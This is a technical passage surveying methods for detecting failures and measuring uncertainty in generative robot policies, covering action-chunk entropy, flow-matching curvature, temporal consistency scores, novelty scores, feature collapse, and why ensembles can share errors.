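If a generative policy has learned what to do from the demonstrations, the action chunks it samples for one observation should cluster around one motion or a few distinct ones. Variance is a poor test of this because it is also large when the samples form two tight clusters that are far apart. Römer and colleagues (2025) therefore use an entropy, action-chunk entropy (ACE), as one half of their failure predictor, FIPER.

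At each decision, the program samples a batch of chunks, between 30 and 256 depending on the task. For each of the $H$ future steps in a chunk, it takes the sampled gripper positions, divides the space they occupy into cells, and counts how many samples land in each cell. The cell width is a fixed fraction of the range of motion in a set of successful rollouts. With $p_{i,c}$ as the share of samples in cell $c$ at step $i$, the score is

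$$\text{ACE}=-\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\sum_{c}p_{i,c}\log_2 p_{i,c}.$$

Suppose an axis is divided into cells 1 cm wide and 32 samples fall along it. If half the samples lie 10 cm to the left and half 10 cm to the right, the variance is 100 square centimeters but the entropy is only 1 bit. If the samples instead spread evenly over eight neighboring cells, the variance is about 5 square centimeters and the entropy is 3 bits. ACE gives the evenly spread samples the higher score, which is the correct ranking for a monitor if the left and right positions are both valid and the even spread is not.

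The program treats the steps separately because a histogram over whole chunks would need far too many samples. As a result, ACE counts one choice repeatedly. Two paths that stay apart for all eight steps of a chunk contribute 8 bits, although the choice between them carries only 1 bit. Valid alternatives therefore still raise the score, though by less than they raise a variance. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that if the demonstrations vary a lot, ACE can be high even in successful rollouts, which raises the alarm threshold and lets failures go undetected.

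Some vision-language-action models output actions as discrete tokens, the way a language model outputs words, and then no sampling is necessary. The network already assigns a probability to every possible token. Token entropy is $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$ over the vocabulary, averaged over the tokens in the output. Perplexity uses only the probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_n$ of the $n$ tokens in the sequence it scores:

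$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log q_j\right).$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 give a perplexity of about 2.5, equivalent to choosing each token from about 2.5 equally likely options. Neither formula accounts for what the tokens mean. A policy that splits its probability evenly between two adjacent gripper positions gets the same entropy as one that splits it evenly between opposite ends of the table. In a flow-matching policy such as SmolVLA, the actions are not tokens, so these scores can only describe the vision-language backbone. Keller and colleagues found them nearly useless there for predicting which tasks fail.

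These scores all describe the output distribution of one trained function. They mainly measure aleatoric uncertainty and do not account for the possibility that a different function would have fitted the demonstrations equally well. If the policy's samples for an unfamiliar object are all nearly the same wrong motion, they fall in the same cell and ACE is zero.

### Why entropy can still follow data coverage

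Even so, ACE sometimes behaves like an epistemic score in experiments. Keller and colleagues examined policies on ten LIBERO tasks, only three of which had demonstrations in the initial training data. ACE ranked the tasks by their number of demonstrations with a rank correlation of 0.64. The policy had to extrapolate on the seven tasks without demonstrations, and its sampled actions happened to spread more widely on them.

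The training loss constrains the action distribution only at observations like those in the demonstrations. Elsewhere, its width depends on how the network extrapolates. The distribution often widens there, but it need not, and a wide distribution does not represent uncertainty about which function is right. Keller and colleagues then added ten rounds of randomly chosen demonstrations, after which every task had some. The correlation for ACE fell to 0.21, while the correlation for velocity-field disagreement between two policies still reached 0.82. Once no task lacked data, differences in how many ways a task can be done probably had more influence on the entropy. A benchmark that mixes trained tasks with entirely untrained ones will therefore overstate how well an entropy score works.

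### The path from noise to action

Drawing dozens of chunks at every decision takes computation. A flow-matching policy leaves a trace of its uncertainty in the single chunk that it generates anyway, as Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, show. Their argument starts from the velocity that an ideally trained network would output,

$$v(x,s,o)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x_1\mid x_s=x,\,o]-x}{1-s},$$

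where $x_1$ is the finished chunk. The velocity always points toward the average of the finished chunks that are still possible given the current, partly noisy state. If only one action is possible, this target never moves, and the chunk travels from noise to action in a straight line at constant speed.

When several actions are possible, the target changes during generation. Suppose an action is either $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, and generation starts from a noise value of 0.5. At $s=0$ the noise carries no information about the action, so the target is the average, 0, and the velocity is $-0.5$. But the path ends at $+1$, so it must reverse direction.

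Rao and colleagues measure this bending with a score called *accel*. It adds up how much the velocity changes from one solver step to the next and divides the total by the average speed $\bar v$. Over the first $p$ steps, with velocities $v_0,\dots,v_{p-1}$, this gives

$$\text{accel}_p=\frac{1}{\bar v}\sum_{i=0}^{p-2}\left\|v_{i+1}-v_i\right\|.$$

One-dimensional velocities of 2, 2 and 2 give a score of 0, and velocities of 1, 2 and 3 give a score of 1. Because of the division, the score does not depend on the overall size of the motion.

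For a narrow action distribution and an exact velocity field, the expected score grows in proportion to the variance of the possible actions. Trained networks meet neither condition exactly, so the paper also compares *accel* with the spread of resampled chunks. Over the whole path, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 across twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Leaving out the last steps usually raised the correlation, because the factor $1/(1-s)$ magnifies small errors near the end.

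So *accel* approximates sample spread with little computation and, like sample spread, does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In the velocity fields that Rao and colleagues plotted for the policy π0.5, paths bent sharply in unfamiliar situations, but they also bent when the gripper was about to close on a mug and either closing or waiting was plausible. The score also stayed low in a kitchen task where the robot turned on the wrong burner when it should have turned another one off. The mistake presumably arose when the instruction was interpreted, before the flow began, so the flow had a clear target. In an undertrained model, paths can also bend because the network has not learned a smooth field.

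The training loss offers another way to examine the generation process. Diff-DAgger, a method that decides when a robot should ask an expert for help, uses the loss of a diffusion policy. Rao and colleagues adapted it to flow matching for comparison. Their version takes a generated chunk $a$, mixes it with fresh noise $\epsilon_j$ at $K$ random levels $s_j$, and averages the error that the network makes in recovering the direction from noise to chunk:

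$$\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left\|v\big(s_ja+(1-s_j)\epsilon_j,\;s_j,\;o\big)-(a-\epsilon_j)\right\|^2.$$

Even a perfect network cannot always bring the loss to zero, so a high loss does not necessarily mean poor training. In the example with actions at $-1$ and $+1$, the best prediction at $s=0$ is $-\epsilon$, and the correct answer is either $-1-\epsilon$ or $1-\epsilon$. The squared error is 1 in both cases, however many demonstrations the network was trained on. The loss also checks the network only against its own output. If a policy confidently generates the wrong chunk, it will tend to recover that chunk from noise easily, and the loss will be low.

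### Change between successive predictions

When a policy predicts 16 actions and executes 8 before predicting again, it plans the next 8 twice, once before and once after observing the results of the first 8. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, compare the two plans using a score they call STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency). A plan implies that its actions will have certain effects. If a cup moves as it did in the demonstrations, the new plan should continue the old one, but if the cup slips, the plans should diverge.

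Two single chunks could differ by chance, so STAC compares batches of them. One of its distance measures is the maximum mean discrepancy. Let $a,a'$ be samples of the overlapping actions from the old prediction and $b,b'$ samples from the new one. Then

$$\hat D=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)],\qquad k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{\beta}\right),$$

where the similarity $k$ is 1 for identical action sequences and close to 0 for very different ones. The program adds up the distances from the start of the rollout and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

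Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and let $k$ be 1 for two paths on the same side and 0 otherwise. If all old samples go left and all new ones go right, the distance is $1+1-0=2$, and an alarm may well be justified. If the old samples are split evenly and the new ones all go left, the distance is $0.5+1-1=0.5$, even though the robot has only started to go left and the new observation rules out the other side. Römer and colleagues object that STAC tends to treat such ordinary commitment to one option as inconsistency.

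STAC can also make the opposite error. If the old and new samples are both evenly split, the distance is $0.5+0.5-1=0$, even though two successive draws could send the arm first one way and then the other. STAC misses this because it measures whether the distribution changed, and here it stayed evenly split.

A larger limitation, which Agia and colleagues acknowledge, is that STAC misses failures in which the policy's plans stay consistent, such as when it stalls, drifts off or puts an object in the wrong place. They therefore run STAC alongside a vision-language model that judges from video whether the robot is making progress. STAC also needs successive predictions to share some actions, so it can't be used on the policies that Lee and Har tested, which execute each chunk in full before predicting again.

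The running sum also depends on the length of the rollout. A failed rollout usually continues until the time limit, so its sum can pass the threshold even if no single distance was unusual. Römer and colleagues found that cumulative scores detected failures late, and largely because of rollout length.

### Novelty of the input

Novelty scores measure how closely the observation resembles earlier ones and don't use the action. They are usually computed from an embedding, the vector of numbers that the policy's encoder produces from the images and other inputs. The simplest is the distance from the new embedding to the nearest of a few dozen cluster centers. The scores below differ mainly in how they define distance.

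Random network distillation trains a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the outputs of another small network, the target, on familiar data. The target's weights are random and never change. The score is the distance between the two networks' outputs. As a simplified example, suppose the target computes $z^2$ and the predictor is a straight line fitted to data close to $z=1$. The predictor ends up near $2z-1$, so its error is about $(z-1)^2$, which is 0.01 at $z=1.1$ and 4 at $z=3$. The target's function can be arbitrary, as long as it is complicated enough that the predictor cannot match it where it has no data.

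Römer and colleagues apply this to the policy's observation embeddings and call the score RND-OE. Their target has four layers and their predictor has six, so that the predictor can fit familiar data well. They train the predictor on 50 successful rollouts in simulation, or 10 on a real robot, rather than on the demonstrations. "Familiar" therefore means similar to situations in which the policy has already succeeded, which is useful for a failure monitor but isn't the same as being covered by the demonstrations.

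Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduce the score logpZO and a detector called FAIL-Detect in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* They train a separate flow model on observations from successful trajectories and use it to map a new observation to a point $Z$ in the space of Gaussian noise. The score is $\|Z\|^2$. For a familiar observation with 64 numbers, $Z$ should look like a draw from a standard Gaussian, so the score should be about 64, with a standard deviation of about 11. A score of 100 would suggest that the observation is unfamiliar.

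This score differs from the observation's probability density, which would require a correction for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space. Xu and colleagues leave out the correction because it is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Without it, the score can make an unfamiliar observation look familiar. Suppose the familiar observations form two identical clusters, one on each side of the origin. By symmetry, an exact flow carries the midpoint to $Z=0$, so the midpoint gets the lowest possible score, even though no familiar observation is near it and the density there would be low.

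*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models of the full density can rate anomalous inputs as likely, partly because flow models of images tend to learn correlations between nearby pixels rather than what the image shows. Xu and colleagues noticed a related problem in their own scores, which sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

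### Kernel variance

Keller and colleagues measure coverage more directly. They treat the embeddings of the training demonstrations as points at which some unknown function has been observed, and compute how uncertain a Gaussian process would remain about that function at a new embedding $z$. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs have similar values. Its remaining variance does not depend on the observed values, so nobody has to specify what the function is. With training embeddings $Z=(z_1,\dots,z_N)$, the score is

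$$u(z)=k(z,z)-k(z,Z)\left(K_{ZZ}+\lambda I\right)^{-1}k(Z,z),\qquad k(z,z')=\exp\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $K_{ZZ}$ contains the similarities between all pairs of training embeddings, $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that stands for noise.

Take two training embeddings at 0 and 10 on a line, with $\ell=1$ and $\lambda=0.01$. They are too far apart to influence each other, so near the first one the formula reduces to $u(z)=1-k(z,0)^2/1.01$:

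| New embedding $z$ | Similarity to nearest training embedding | Score $u(z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |
| 5 | 0.000004 | 1.00 |

The midpoint at 5 gets the maximum score, unlike in the logpZO example. If the demonstrations include $n$ copies of the same embedding, that embedding's score is $\lambda/(n+\lambda)$, which falls as $n$ grows. But the first demonstration causes almost all of the drop, from 1 to 0.01. The next 49 lower it only to 0.0002, even if the policy needed all of them to learn the motion.

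The formula is closely related to the last-layer Laplace approximation. Replacing the Gaussian similarity with the inner product of two feature vectors turns $u(z)$ into the Laplace variance times $\lambda$. The Gaussian version has the advantage that $u(z)$ always returns to 1 far from the data.

Keller and colleagues apply the formula to embeddings from two places in SmolVLA. KV-CTX uses the final states of the vision-language backbone, averaged over each camera image and over the instruction, together with eight numbers that describe the robot's state, including the reported position of the gripper. KV-DEC uses the last hidden state of the part that generates the action, at the ninth of ten flow steps and always from the same starting noise. Both scores compress or rescale the embeddings first, so that a few strongly varying coordinates do not dominate the distances. Scoring the start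 of a task requires only the first observation of every demonstration. Monitoring the whole rollout also requires later frames, so Keller and colleagues include every tenth one.

### Novelty is not error

Keller and colleagues made many changes to images, instructions and scenes, including the mild camera noise that raised a novelty score without any observed loss of success. Across these changes, larger scores tended to go with larger losses of success. But among the changes that KV-DEC detected almost perfectly, the loss ranged from under 20 percentage points to complete failure, and success fell by about 40 points under some scene changes that it detected only moderately well. A policy can also fail on a familiar observation, because it may not have learned the task well from its demonstrations.

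FIPER handles harmless novelty by raising an alarm only when RND-OE and ACE, each summed over recent decisions, both exceed their thresholds. This removes many false alarms, but it also misses cases where a policy confidently takes the wrong action in a new situation, because ACE is then low.

Some changes do not appear in the current image. In one of Römer and colleagues' tasks, a robot folds a rope into a pretzel. If someone twists the rope about its own axis beforehand, the first image looks normal, but the rope springs back once the robot has put one end down. Ward and colleagues address this kind of change with a network trained on normal operation to predict the next observation from recent observations and actions. Its predicted uncertainty was generally higher when they reduced the friction in a simulated pushing task. Because their method scores a history rather than a single image,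 it can respond to how things move as well as how they look.

### Feature collapse

Novelty scores on embeddings assume that different inputs have different embeddings. This assumption fails under feature collapse, when the network maps inputs that differ in important ways to nearly the same vector. Suppose every demonstration shows a robot picking up a mug, and the correct motion depends only on where the mug stands. The network can fit the data perfectly with an embedding that encodes the object's position but not its identity. A knife in the same place then has the same embedding as the mug, so any score computed from the embedding is the same for both, including kernel variance (0.01), RND-OE and logpZO. If the policy generates its actions from that embedding, it will grasp the knife as it would the mug, and its samples will scatter no more than usual.

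The last-layer Laplace approximation has the same weakness, because training on actions does not require the network to keep details that made no difference to the demonstrated actions. It is often impossible to tell from the demonstrations whether those details matter. The network can safely discard a mug's color, for example, but perhaps not its weight or fragility.

Keller and colleagues showed that a change in a policy's input can become harder to detect inside the policy. They shifted the robot's reported gripper position by 3 cm and left everything else alone. A kernel-variance score on the raw state values separated shifted from normal observations with an AUROC of 1.00. The same kind of score reached only 0.69 on the state's representation after the transformer had mixed it with the other inputs. KV-CTX was at chance, 0.50. The raw state makes up only 8 of the 2,888 numbers that KV-CTX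 receives and compresses to 512, so the score's own compression probably hid the difference here. Averaging over image tokens can hide a small object in the same way.

One remedy is to train the network to preserve distances between inputs. In some architectures, spectral normalization does this by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input. Keller and colleagues decided against it because they wanted a score that works on any finished policy, and spectral normalization would change the policy and require retraining.

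Computing the score closer to the input avoids some of the loss but creates other problems. Römer and colleagues tried random network distillation on raw images and found it significantly worse than on embeddings. They argue that the encoder helps by removing visual noise irrelevant to the task. Early representations also treat each input separately. Keller and colleagues paired familiar scenes with familiar instructions from other tasks, which named objects absent from the scene. Scores computed on the raw inputs detected these mismatches no better than chance, because each input was familiar by itself. KV-DEC, which reads the policy just before it outputs an action, detected every mismatch.

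## Why the members of an ensemble can agree and all be wrong

Training more policies does not prevent feature collapse. If every member discards the details that distinguish a knife from a mug, they will agree on the wrong grasp. Feature collapse is only one cause of shared errors, which are mistakes that all members make in the same way. Disagreement does not detect shared errors, whatever their cause.

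### What disagreement leaves out

Let $f$ be the right sideways motion for some observation, and let $y$ be a demonstrated motion, which scatters around $f$ with variance $\sigma^2$. A policy's prediction $a$ depends on its training demonstrations and its random seed. Let $m$ be the average prediction over all seeds and over all the data sets that the same demonstrators could have recorded. Then

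$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-a)^2\right]=\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(m-f)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(a-m)^2\right]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The cross terms vanish because the noise and the deviations from $m$ both average to zero. Engineers compute disagreement from the members' predictions without knowing $f$, so it can estimate only the variance.

Suppose the right action is 0 cm and five members predict 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0 cm. Their mean is 4.0 cm and their variance is $(0+0.01+0.01+0+0)/5=0.004$ square centimeters. Their mean squared error is $(16+16.81+15.21+16+16)/5=16.004$. The difference, 16, is the square of their shared 4 cm error. Adding a thousand members of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the variance but would not reduce the shared error. Members that predict $-2$, $-1$, 0, 1 and 2 cm have a variance of 2, 500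 times higher, even though their average is exactly right.

Part of the offset may come from the particular demonstrations rather than from bias. All five members learned from the same demonstrations, and a different set might have shifted all their predictions. Suppose three equally likely data sets give ensembles centered on 4, 1 and $-2$ cm. Then $m=1$, the squared bias is 1, and the variance between data sets is $(9+0+9)/3=6$. The variance within an ensemble trained on any one of these data sets is only the 0.004 that comes from seeds, which reflects neither the bias nor the variance between data sets.

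### The argument that epistemic estimates are incomplete

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) uses this decomposition to argue that current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. It counts bias as epistemic uncertainty because better data or a better model could remove it. Even a large neural network that can represent almost any function can be biased, because it learns from limited data, and regularization such as weight decay or early stopping pulls every training run toward similar, smoother functions. Training may then miss the right function in a consistent direction.

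Some of this bias ends up in the wrong column. Many regression networks predict a variance along with the mean and learn both by maximizing the likelihood of the data. The variance they learn has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]=(f-\hat f)^2+\sigma^2,$$

where $\hat f$ is the predicted mean. If demonstrations scatter with a variance of 0.25 and all members miss by 4 cm, each member learns a variance of about 16.25. The usual split then labels 16.25 as aleatoric and 0.004 as epistemic, and an engineer would conclude that more data cannot help. This mislabeling requires demonstrations that expose the miss. For an object that appears in none of them, the predicted variance may stay at 0.25, and then neither term contains the error.

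To measure the missing parts, Jiménez and colleagues used a problem with a known answer, the function $\sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)$ plus noise of variance $x^4$. Below $x=0.4$ the function oscillates quickly with almost no noise, and above that it is smooth but noisy. They trained a deep ensemble of ten small networks on one data set. As a reference, they drew 20 data sets, trained ten networks on each, and computed the variance across all 200 networks.

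With 100 training examples, the ensemble's variance averaged 0.007, compared with 0.041 for the reference. Its predictions deviated from the true function by 0.147 on average. The square of that is about 0.022, so the bias term was at least three times the ensemble's variance. In the oscillating region, where the predictions were least accurate, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low and its estimate of noise was far too high. With 500 examples, the ensemble's variance fell to 0.004, but the average deviation fell only to 0.100.

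The comparison with the reference is imperfect. At almost every point, seeds contributed more to the reference variance than data sets did. If that also holds with 100 examples, the seed part alone should average about 0.02. The ensemble varies seeds, yet its variance was well below that figure too. Training length may be one reason, since the reference networks trained for 500 epochs and the ensembles for between 50 and 500.

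The gap was smaller for networks predicting the logarithm of trip duration from records of 1.2 million New York taxi trips. The reference variance, computed from five networks trained on each of 100 separate subsets, was 0.0129, of which seeds accounted for 0.0096. An ensemble trained on 1 percent of the records had a variance of 0.0083 and underestimated the variance for roughly 70 to 80 percent of the test trips. Relying on one data set therefore left out about a quarter of the variance. Bias is probably the bigger problem, but it can't be measured here because the true function for taxi trips is unknown.

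Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, but their results do not quite support this for every method. The advice fits deep ensembles better than the Laplace approximation, which gave an average variance of 4.2 on the synthetic problem with 100 examples, about a hundred times the reference. The networks in this experiment were biased because they underfitted their training data. A large robot policy usually fits its demonstrations closely, and its shared errors are more likely to arise where it has to extrapolate. The decomposition also covers that case, but the sizes measured in this experiment may not carry over to robot policies.

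### Two attempts to measure the missing part

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, found the same failure with plentiful data. An ensemble that could not follow rapid changes in the true probabilities settled on a wrong answer with low uncertainty. Their remedy is to collect two independent responses to each input and train the model to predict both, with the first response available when it predicts the second. A model that already knows the distribution gains nothing from this peek. For a response with predicted probability $p(y)$, the estimated squared gap to the true probability is

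$$p(y)\left[p(y\mid y)-p(y)\right],$$

where $p(y\mid y)$ is the probability of $y$ as the second response after $y$ was the first.

Suppose a model predicts heads with a probability of 0.5. If the coin is fair, observing one head doesn't change the prediction, and the estimate is $0.5\,(0.5-0.5)=0$. Now suppose half the coins land heads 90 percent of the time and half 10 percent, and the model cannot tell them apart. The probability of a second head after the first is then 0.82, and the estimate is $0.5\,(0.82-0.5)=0.16$. This is the true squared gap, since 0.9 and 0.1 are both 0.4 away from 0.5. The members of an ordinary ensemble could all predict 0.5 in both cases.

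Using the method on a robot would require two operators to each choose an action for the same observation, and ordinary demonstrations do not include such pairs. The method also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so it could expose a policy's bias in familiar situations, but its guarantee would not cover a new object or a moved camera.

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) partly answers the incompleteness argument by arguing that a particular model's estimates may still be trustworthy and that this can be tested. The test, called epistemic calibration, groups inputs that receive the same set of member predictions. Within each group, the variance among the members should equal their mean squared distance from the true frequency of the outcome. The five members at 4 cm would fail an analogous test for actions, because their variance is 0.004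 and their mean squared error is 16.004.

The mean squared distance is the variance plus the squared bias, so it can match the variance only if the group's average prediction is right. Hoarau's criterion can therefore detect bias with labeled data, but it does not let disagreement reveal bias without labels. Hoarau also proves that when a model meets the criterion, the spread carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean prediction contains. In binary tasks built from small photographs, Monte Carlo dropout was fairly well calibrated and random forests were poorly calibrated. However, opposite errors in the same group can cancel, and a robot's owner would need labeled outcomes from the conditions in which the robot works.

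### Why disagreement may shrink in large models

In large models there may also be less disagreement to measure. Kirsch (2024) explains in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that if the predictions of single networks have variance $v$, the averages of $M$ independent networks have variance $v/M$, so a variance of 4 falls to 0.25 with 16 networks. The average predictions of several 16-member ensembles would therefore differ little even far from the data, although the individual networks disagree as much as before. Kirsch shows that the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of ensemble also goes to zero as the ensembles gain members.

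The conjecture is that a wide network does something similar internally. Its layers combine the outputs of many units, which may average away differences between the units, so that separately trained wide networks produce similar outputs. Kirsch calls this loss of disagreement epistemic uncertainty collapse.

Kirsch took 24 image classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles and grouped them in several ways, from 24 single networks to two ensembles of 12. As the groups grew, they disagreed less on unfamiliar pictures of house numbers, and the AUROC for telling these from familiar pictures fell modestly.

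The evidence for single networks is less direct. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also trained ten masks that each select part of one very wide network's weights. The resulting ten sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But the training objective rewarded the masks for being different, so the experiment doesn't show that the network was averaging over such parts before the masks were trained. Kirsch acknowledges that the results fit the conjecture but don't prove it.

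None of these networks controlled a robot. Disagreement persists in SmolVLA, where VFD between two policies still varied with the number of demonstrations per task, but SmolVLA is small for a vision-language-action model. A collapse in disagreement is also harmless wherever the members agree on the right action. The danger is that averaging removes variance but not bias. In the five-member example, the disagreement would fall from 0.004 to almost zero, while the squared error would remain 16.

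### What the members of a robot ensemble have in common

The demonstrations are one source of shared error. Suppose an operator always closed the gripper a centimeter too high, which worked because all the cups were tall. Every member would learn this habit, so they would agree on a grasp that misses a shallow bowl.

Members fine-tuned from the same checkpoint can also inherit its errors. If the pretrained vision encoder barely distinguishes clear glass from the table behind it, reshuffling the fine-tuning data will probably not produce a member that can tell them apart.

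Members can also learn the same shortcut, a cue that predicts the action in the demonstrations without being the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving policy whose input image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy can fit the demonstrations by braking when the light is on. On the road it then fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the policy brakes. Every member can learn this rule, whatever its random seed, and the rule is simpler than recognizing pedestrians, so the members' predictions could well agree on not braking. A novelty score might also stay low, since the demonstrations contain many frames with the light off.

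To study the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of five control tasks, among them a simulated hopping robot and the video game Pong. All policies reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it or never matched them. In Pong, the extra input lowered the held-out loss but made the policy play worse. Held-out validation, which Jiménez and colleagues suggest as a separate check for bias, would therefore have selected the worse policy. In more recent robotics work on the problem, *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) represents the parts of an observation and the action as a causal graph.

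Policies can also learn shortcuts from large mixed data sets. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from separately recorded sub-datasets. In simulation, they told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a coke can instead, a task that occurs only in a different sub-dataset.

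Their explanation is that each sub-dataset has its own few tasks and its own camera views, so the view gives away the task and the policy can ignore the instruction. For two equally large sub-datasets with no tasks or views in common, they measure this link by a normalized mutual information,

$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and of the views within each sub-dataset. With one task and one view in each, $C=0$ and $\bar I=1$, so the view determines the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common views in each, all four entropies are 2 bits, and $\bar I$ falls to $4/12\approx 0.33$. The formula assumes that every task appears from every view of its sub-dataset.

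Xing and colleagues tested this in LIBERO by training policies on two sub-datasets that differed in camera view and object position, then swapping the views. When the sub-datasets were narrow and far apart, Diffusion Policy, MiniVLA and π0 all acted according to the camera view and never succeeded. A real arm controlled by a fine-tuned π0 succeeded in 20 percent of trials with swapped views. Human raters gave it a shortcut score of 0.6 out of 1 for how often it did the task that belonged to the camera view.

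Neither de Haan et al. nor Xing et al. measured how closely the members of an ordinary ensemble agree in such cases. The closest evidence is the three policies that went for the coke can, but they could have reached for it along different paths, and a disagreement score might then have been high. A shortcut score of 0.6 is also consistent with seeds relying on the camera view to different degrees.

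Keller and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that conflicting inputs can make members disagree. When they gave policies instructions that did not match the scene, VFD detected the mismatch with an AUROC of 0.97. But they had not trained a known shortcut into those policies. A direct test would be to fine-tune π0 several times on the two-view data, swap the views, and compare how much the members disagree when they do the wrong task with how much they disagree when they do the right one.

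### Making the members differ

Resampling the demonstrations is the simplest way to add variation from the data, but it did not help in the experiments by Jiménez and colleagues. When each member trained on a resample 60 percent as large as the data set, the ensemble's variance was 0.006 on the synthetic problem and 0.0082 on the taxi trips, compared with 0.007 and 0.0083 for the ordinary ensemble. Resampling also does not remove a perfect shortcut. If the brake light is on in every frame in which the driver brakes, it is on in all of those frames in any resample.

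Random prior functions are a more direct way to make the members disagree. Each member's output is the sum of a fixed random network and a trainable one, and training adjusts the trainable part until the sum fits the demonstrations. Near the data, the trainable part cancels the random one. Elsewhere, training doesn't enforce this, so the members' outputs tend to differ. If three trained parts all extrapolate to 4 cm and the random parts add 2, $-1$ and 3 cm, the members output 6, 3 and 7 cm, with a variance of about 2.9 cm².

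The engineer sets the size of this effect by scaling the random networks. The added disagreement mainly measures distance from the training data, much as random network distillation does. It would help little with the brake light, because a frame with the light off resembles many training frames, on which the random parts cancel. None of the eight methods that Jiménez and colleagues compared, or of those that Hoarau tested, includes random priors, so the argument for using them here is based on how they work, not on measured results.

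Models with different architectures may still share blind spots. In experiments by Xing and colleagues, Diffusion Policy, MiniVLA and π0 all learned to follow the camera view despite their differences. Diffusion Policy has a small image network and takes no instruction, MiniVLA generates actions token by token, and π0 uses flow matching after extensive pretraining on robot data. Xing and colleagues varied the training conditions between models and did not compare their actions, so the models may still have disagreed in useful ways. Disagreement is also harder to measure across architectures. VFD, for instance, needs velocity fields defined over the same action chunks, and a token-based policy has no velocity field.

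Giving members different inputs addresses the cause more directly, because a member whose input excludes the dashboard cannot rely on its light. de Haan and colleagues train one network with random subsets of its inputs masked, so each mask defines a different policy. They run a mixture of these policies, ask the expert about the states where the policies disagree most, and use the answers to find the best mask. On a simple car-control task and the hopping robot, this method found the true causes of the expert's actions with far fewer questions than DAgger needed.

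On the Atari games, choosing masks by the reward they earned worked, but choosing them by asking the expert did not. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward. The method also needs inputs that separate into meaningful parts. For images, they first trained a network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, and even 30 numbers allow about a billion masks. Policies whose masks hide information they need will disagree even in ordinary situations.

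Better data can remove the shared error, which no disagreement score does. When Xing and colleagues added demonstrations of a third object from both camera views to the real-arm data, the shortcut score fell from 0.6 to 0, and success with swapped views rose from 20 to 75 percent. Generating artificial images from the other view also raised success, to 55 percent. But variety has to be independent of the task. When they increased the number of views from two to ten and gave each task its own view, MiniVLA's success fell to zero.

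An engineer can also keep the ensemble unchanged and add a novelty score, since the two miss different failures. For example, a score on the raw state values detected the false gripper position perfectly, while VFD got an AUROC of only 0.62. Swapped views would be harder to detect, because the view and the instruction are each familiar. A score computed late in the policy, such as KV-DEC, might still respond to the combination. But if the policy has learned to ignore the instruction, its late features may no longer reflect the mismatch, in which case the novelty score fails along with the ensemble.

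### Whether a ranking is enough

An uncertainty estimate that is too small can still be useful to a monitor if risky situations score higher than safe ones. A conformal threshold depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing them all by six would not change which situations the monitor flags. Keller and colleagues make this point about decisions such as when to hand over to a supervisor, but add that the right order is not guaranteed.

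Shared error can make a ranking of situations by disagreement wrong. Suppose five members predict 0.0, 0.1, $-0.1$, 0.0 and 0.0 cm when the right action is 0. Their variance is 0.004 cm², the same as for the members clustered around 4 cm, so no threshold or rescaling of the variance can separate the two cases. The ranking is therefore useful only to the extent that bias and variance rise together across situations.

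Bias and disagreement may often rise together, since sparse data can increase both. Jiménez and colleagues describe bias as largely uncorrelated with the epistemic estimates, but the table they cite gives averages for each method. For example, evidential deep learning, which trains one network to output its own uncertainty, had the smallest variance (0.003) and the largest deviation (0.269). These averages compare methods, whereas a monitor uses one method to rank situations. The paper's plots of the oscillating region are more relevant because they show a single ensemble with low disagreement where it was most wrong.

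Kirsch's experiments are more favorable to ranking inputs by disagreement. As the digit networks became wider, their disagreement shrank, but the AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing rose slightly, so the ranking had not degraded. For the regrouped photograph classifiers, the ranking got somewhat worse. Both results concern how well disagreement detects unfamiliar images, but a policy can also be wrong on familiar ones.

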